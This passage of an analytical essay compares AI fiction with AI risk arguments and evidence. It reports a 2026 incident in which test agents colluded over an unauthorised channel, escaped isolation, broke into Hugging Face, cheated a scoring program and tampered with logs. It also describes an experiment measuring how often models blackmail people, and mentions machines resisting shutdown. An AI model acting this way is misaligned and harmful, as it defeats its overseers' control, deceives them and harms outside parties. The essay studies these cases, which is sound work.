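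The logic is sound, but Yudkowsky has less support for his claim about how much films distort judgement. He reasons that if glimpsing one word can influence people's estimates, a two-hour film must do far more. The few experiments with films haven't found large effects on opinion, though they couldn't measure the effect of a lifetime of films.

### Dismissing a warning because it resembles a film

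A film about something is no more evidence that it won't happen than that it will. People in Forster's "The Machine Stops" talk to each other through glowing plates, but that was no reason to think video calls were impossible.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) complains that critics of AI risk often attack the plots of films, and that some have even attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them. He thinks these attacks gave the public the false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered. Eden was hardly neutral, since he had co-edited a book on the subject and paid for the report himself. But the critics of the killer-robots campaign and the investor Marc Andreessen argued in much the way he describes.

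An idea's resemblance to a film justifies asking where the idea came from. Listeners can ignore a forecast of war with robots if its only basis is a film, but they have to address any experiment or argument offered for it.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the objections of AI risk sceptics by the kind of mistaken thinking behind each one, with mixed success. Their method assumes that every objection is a mistake, but an objection that sounds complacent may still be right.

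### Stories as thought experiments

Sarah Dillon describes stories about AI as thought experiments, or imagined cases that test an idea. This suggests a better use for them than forecasting, which many of them don't attempt. Readers can learn something by asking whether they would take soma, the drug in *Brave New World*, even if they don't believe in it. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), which the Royal Society praises, explores what a relationship with an AI might mean when the AI looks like an animal instead of a person.

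A story tends to be more useful to the debate when readers can check each step without relying on the author. In "Runaround", once Asimov has explained how strong each law is, anybody can work out why the robot Speedy runs in circles. In *R.U.R.*, the robot Radius wants to be master because Čapek decided that he would. The play gives readers reason to ask whether a real machine might want the same, but no way to find out.

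People who study these stories often say the problem is too little variety. The University of Cambridge article on the subject expresses hope that more diverse stories could influence AI research and the data that AI systems learn from. Variety would help with Yudkowsky's complaint about framing, since people who can imagine many futures are less likely to ask about only one, but adding more invented futures would not make them better evidence.

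Variety is also expensive in film. The Royal Society quotes the director Lana Wachowski as saying that studios approve new films on the basis of past ones, and that nobody can put originality into an economic model. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, and by 2018 a sixth film in the series was on its way.

### What the familiar stories get wrong

The best-known distortion is the stories' portrayal of machines as malicious. Eden argues that the danger lies in machines' indifference to people, not hatred of them. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, not because anyone wants to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. A machine far more capable than us might treat us the same way.

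Eden goes further and says that we can safely ignore the possibility that machines will develop human traits spontaneously. This was more convincing in 2016 than it is now. Chatbots learn from human writing, and the *Story Imprinting* experiment showed that they can pick up spite from a few stories, so the idea of a machine behaving maliciously is no longer absurd.

Machines in stories also tend to have human bodies. The Royal Society gives several reasons: people think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own shape; they imagine machines doing human jobs; and film-makers need parts for actors to play. These bodies reflect human stereotypes, as with the muscular Terminator, the beautiful Ava in *Ex Machina* and the white plastic men in stock photographs. Japan's friendlier robots have bodies too, such as Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat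 mentioned in the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

Giving an artificial mind a human body is misleading because it suggests a single machine, in one place, that somebody could lock in a room. Someone who pictures a robot sitting at her desk may also overlook software that takes over a third of her tasks, or a new kind of business that no longer needs her employer. But plenty of fiction avoids this mistake. Forster's Machine has no single body, and the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) is a mainframe.

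The *Terminator* films, in which the trouble starts when a military computer becomes self-aware, give consciousness too large a role in AI risk. Although consciousness matters a great deal to what people would owe a machine, it matters much less to whether the machine is dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe a sceptical argument that makes the same mistake. According to this argument, nobody understands consciousness or morality, so nobody can predict what advanced AI will be like, and research on its safety is a waste of time. But engineers can test what a system does, such as how well a program plays chess, without knowing whether it feels anything.

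Films also favour a single terrible day, followed by a war that people have some chance of winning. Critics often object that real change is more gradual, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors, describes how people could lose their influence without a fight. Yudkowsky has the opposite complaint, that pictures of robot armies marching against humans after a long struggle make people forget that a superintelligence might win at once. He quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch. Nobody knows which of these views about speed is right, but on either view there may be no war that people could win.

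The lone inventor is the distortion most relevant to policy. Victor Frankenstein works in secret, and so does the reclusive businessman who builds Ava in *Ex Machina*. Such stories make it easy to see who is to blame, but they leave out investors, customers, rivals and regulators. At one of the Royal Society's workshops, people who had taken part in the dispute over genetically modified crops recalled that the public had wanted to know who was developing the crops and who would benefit. Stories about a lone inventor hardly raise these questions, but *R.U.R.* does, because it has customers all over the world and company directors who argue about demand.

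### How much damage did the distortions do?

The Royal Society thinks that misleading stories about AI can do a lot of damage. Stories about humanoid robots may distract people from problems that are harder to dramatize, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure. Governments may regulate something that doesn't need it, or fail to regulate something that does. Exaggerated hopes can also do damage. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised electricity "too cheap to meter", and decades later people were still citing it as an inflated claim.

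These conclusions come from discussions among more than 150 experts, so they are informed opinion rather than measurements. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi now provide better evidence on one point. They found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. The risk that a false fear leads to a bad law is harder to test. In the law and policy decisions that someone has traced, the stories were mostly a prompt or a rhetorical flourish, and officials had other reasons for what they did.

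It is also hard to tell in advance which fears are false. In 2018 the Royal Society said that many stories focused on things that were a very small part of AI research or were decades if not centuries away. It listed the robustness of digital infrastructure among the present-day problems that such stories could overshadow. Less than eight years later, AI agents that were supposed to stay isolated broke into another company's computers, an incident that was both a fear from fiction and a problem with infrastructure.

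### Are the fears a portrait of Silicon Valley?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that the serious warnings are distorted as well. His essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published by BuzzFeed News in December 2017, opens with Elon Musk's example of an AI meant to pick strawberries that decides to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth with strawberry fields.

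Chiang argues that technologists find this plausible because the companies they work for already behave this way, pursuing growth single-mindedly, trying to destroy their competitors, and treating the harm they do as somebody else's problem. His example is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He concludes that the technologists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He doesn't accuse them of lying, and points out that Mark Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI despite having as good a reason as anyone to distract the public.

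In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied that a likeness between two things doesn't show that one of them is imaginary. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but this is no evidence against black holes. He thinks companies and the imagined AI resemble each other because both pursue a narrow goal and aren't built to care about anything else. He also distrusts the idea that fear of AI is a psychological projection. Hollywood celebrities campaign about global warming, and Hollywood has its own scandals, but nobody would conclude that global warming is a projection of those scandals.

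Alexander adds that the fear didn't begin in Silicon Valley and credits it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but it is older than their work. In 1960, before Musk was born, Wiener published his example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner. But Wiener's factory was a business run for maximum output, so Chiang seems to be right about where some of the imagery comes from.

Several readers told Alexander he had missed the point, because Chiang was only using AI to criticise capitalism. They were partly right, since most of the essay is about companies and it ends by asking them to behave better. But Chiang also writes that the technologists' fears, though probably genuine, needn't reflect a real threat, and he gives reasons that are about AI.

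Chiang argues that a machine clever enough to destroy humanity should be clever enough to ask whether this was a good idea, but his own comparison with companies answers this. The people who run companies are capable of such insight, he says, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. A machine could likewise understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still have no reason to stop. Chiang also says that superintelligence is so badly defined that we could just as easily imagine a kind genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems. But if we have no idea what it would be like, that is no reassurance. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, it would take a lack of imagination to think that most of the possibilities are safe.

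Chiang later addressed AI more directly. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion and found the idea less plausible the more closely he looked. Whether such an argument is right does not depend on who is afraid of AI.

If Chiang is right about the companies, the warnings are more worrying, because these companies build the most powerful AI systems. A firm that ignores the harm it does while selling car loans may also ignore signs that its software is misbehaving.

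### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good several of its models were at hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to cut them off from the internet. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

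OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a way to cheat on every part of the test, called ExploitGym, within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, used a message board that nobody had authorised. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and 700 of them took part in the attack.

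Accounts of the agents' motive have changed a little. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to noze, METR concluded a month later that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. In both accounts the agents broke in because of the test, and neither suggests that they wanted freedom or revenge.

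This conclusion is fairly reliable but not certain. OpenAI has an interest in saying its models meant no harm. The outsiders had only six days and had to infer the motive largely from records of what the agents wrote and did, and noze says 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

The incident is closer to the misread command than to the revolt it resembles from the outside. The agents did conspire behind their makers' backs, escape and attack somebody. But they were pursuing success on a test that OpenAI had given them, with the score as a proxy for skill at hacking, whereas the rebels in *R.U.R.* want to rule. The difference affects what to expect next, because a machine pursuing a high score, unlike one seeking freedom, may have no reason to carry on after the test. Even so, a more capable system with a longer task might resist being switched off, as Omohundro said of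 his chess robot.

The story of the misread command doesn't fit perfectly either. Midas gets what he asked for, and nobody breaks a rule to give it to him. The agents got around controls that were there to stop them and tried to alter the records, which goes beyond taking a command too literally.

Eden had recommended the sorcerer's apprentice over *The Terminator* ten years earlier, because it is about careless people using powerful forces. The story fits this case well, except that the apprentice can see the water rising. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and the company concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its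 security. There was no single day on which the machines turned against people, and Wiener's patient who can't feel where his own body is would be a better comparison than any of the films.

This was one incident, in a test that asked for hacking and ran with some safeguards reduced. It shows that agents can do such things, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

### What the stories contributed

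The stories raised some questions long before anybody could test them. People might have asked them anyway once computers existed, but Wiener, Turing and Good all said they had taken fiction seriously, and they had no obvious reason to make that up. Eden also thinks some science fiction has improved our understanding of how AI might behave, and he exempts *2001* and *Ex Machina* from his complaints about films.

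Familiar films can also help scientists start a conversation about AI. The Royal Society suggests that researchers mention a well-known film, explain why it is implausible, and then describe what AI can really do. Yudkowsky would advise against this, because he says that making everybody begin by refuting *The Terminator* would be a good way to corrupt the debate. An experiment could settle the disagreement by giving one group an explanation of AI that starts from the film and another group the same explanation without it.

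Fiction has also supplied words. "Robot" comes from the Czech word for the forced labor of serfs, and it is useful because most people no longer associate it with that labor or with the play that introduced it. "Terminator" still reminds people of the films' plot, so it is useful shorthand only when that plot is relevant.

The stories' most valuable contribution is probably the idea that makers are responsible for what they make. Asimov treated his laws as ordinary safety features. Eden quotes him comparing them to the handle on a hammer and to the device that cuts off the power when a current might be flowing through the user. *Frankenstein* adds that the maker has to keep track of his creation and warn the people it might hurt. By that standard, OpenAI did badly before the attack, when it missed the signs, but unlike Victor, it published an account while the facts could still help others.

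Stories can also suggest hypotheses for research. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), a scientist explains that HAL killed the crew in *2001* because he had orders both to report information accurately and to hide the purpose of the mission. If the crew were dead, he would no longer have to lie to them. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, proposes that chatbots are in a similar position. Developers train them to please users and also to suspect that users may have bad intentions. He thinks this makes them flatter people in normal conditions and threaten them when flattery can't help.

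Hryszko tested this with a simplified version of the blackmail scenario Anthropic had used on Claude. He gave four models the same emails and goal, and changed only a short passage about the company. One version contained dull facts about its offices. Another said the model's colleagues had trusted it for 18 months, and a third said some of them doubted it. He ran each version 200 times with each model.

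| Model | Neutral | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the model blackmailed somebody or did something similarly coercive. Telling Gemini that its colleagues trusted it cut the rate by more than half. The differences for the other models are small enough to be due to chance. In another 600 runs with Gemini, the passage about trust had a clear effect only when the model could write private notes before acting.

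The result for Gemini doesn't show that Clarke was right. HAL's trouble was that his orders conflicted, but Hryszko gave every model the same orders and changed how its colleagues regarded it. The passage about trust also told the model that nobody was testing it, and this alone might have changed its behaviour. Hryszko had predicted that distrust would make coercion more common, but for Gemini it didn't. He acknowledges that the finding about behaviour rests mainly on one model and that simpler explanations remain possible. Still, Clarke's explanation led to a testable prediction, part of which failed. A better test would give some models conflicting orders and others consistent ones, and keep everything else the same.

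### The four patterns and the evidence so far

The table compares each story pattern with what has happened since, including the studies of bowel examinations and of companion chatbots.

| Pattern | What the stories claimed | What is documented | What they got wrong | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolt | A created mind comes to hate its maker, or wants to be free, and attacks | Models have blackmailed fictional executives in tests, and OpenAI's agents evaded controls and broke into real systems | Hatred, human bodies and a single day of uprising aren't necessary | Whether a far more capable system could keep people from regaining control |
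| Replacement | Machines outcompete humanity and take its place | Software has taken over particular tasks, and AI companies say that their systems increasingly help to build the next ones | Machines don't compete as a species. Companies and countries compete, using machines | Whether people would keep their power in a world that no longer needed their work |
| Misread command | A servant does exactly what somebody asked, with terrible results | Agents pursued a high test score by means that nobody wanted | The servant may also break rules and hide what it did, and the wish need not be greedy or foolish | Whether developers can specify goals well enough for systems much more capable than today's |
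| Comfortable dependence | People give up freedom or ability because a machine or a ruler keeps them content | In one study without random assignment, doctors found fewer growths without AI after they had begun using it. Heavy users of a chatbot became lonelier, though the chatbot may not be the cause | It doesn't take a World State or a single Machine. People can choose the product, and some complain loudly when it changes | Whether the loss of skill lasts, and whether it spreads from single tasks to a whole society |
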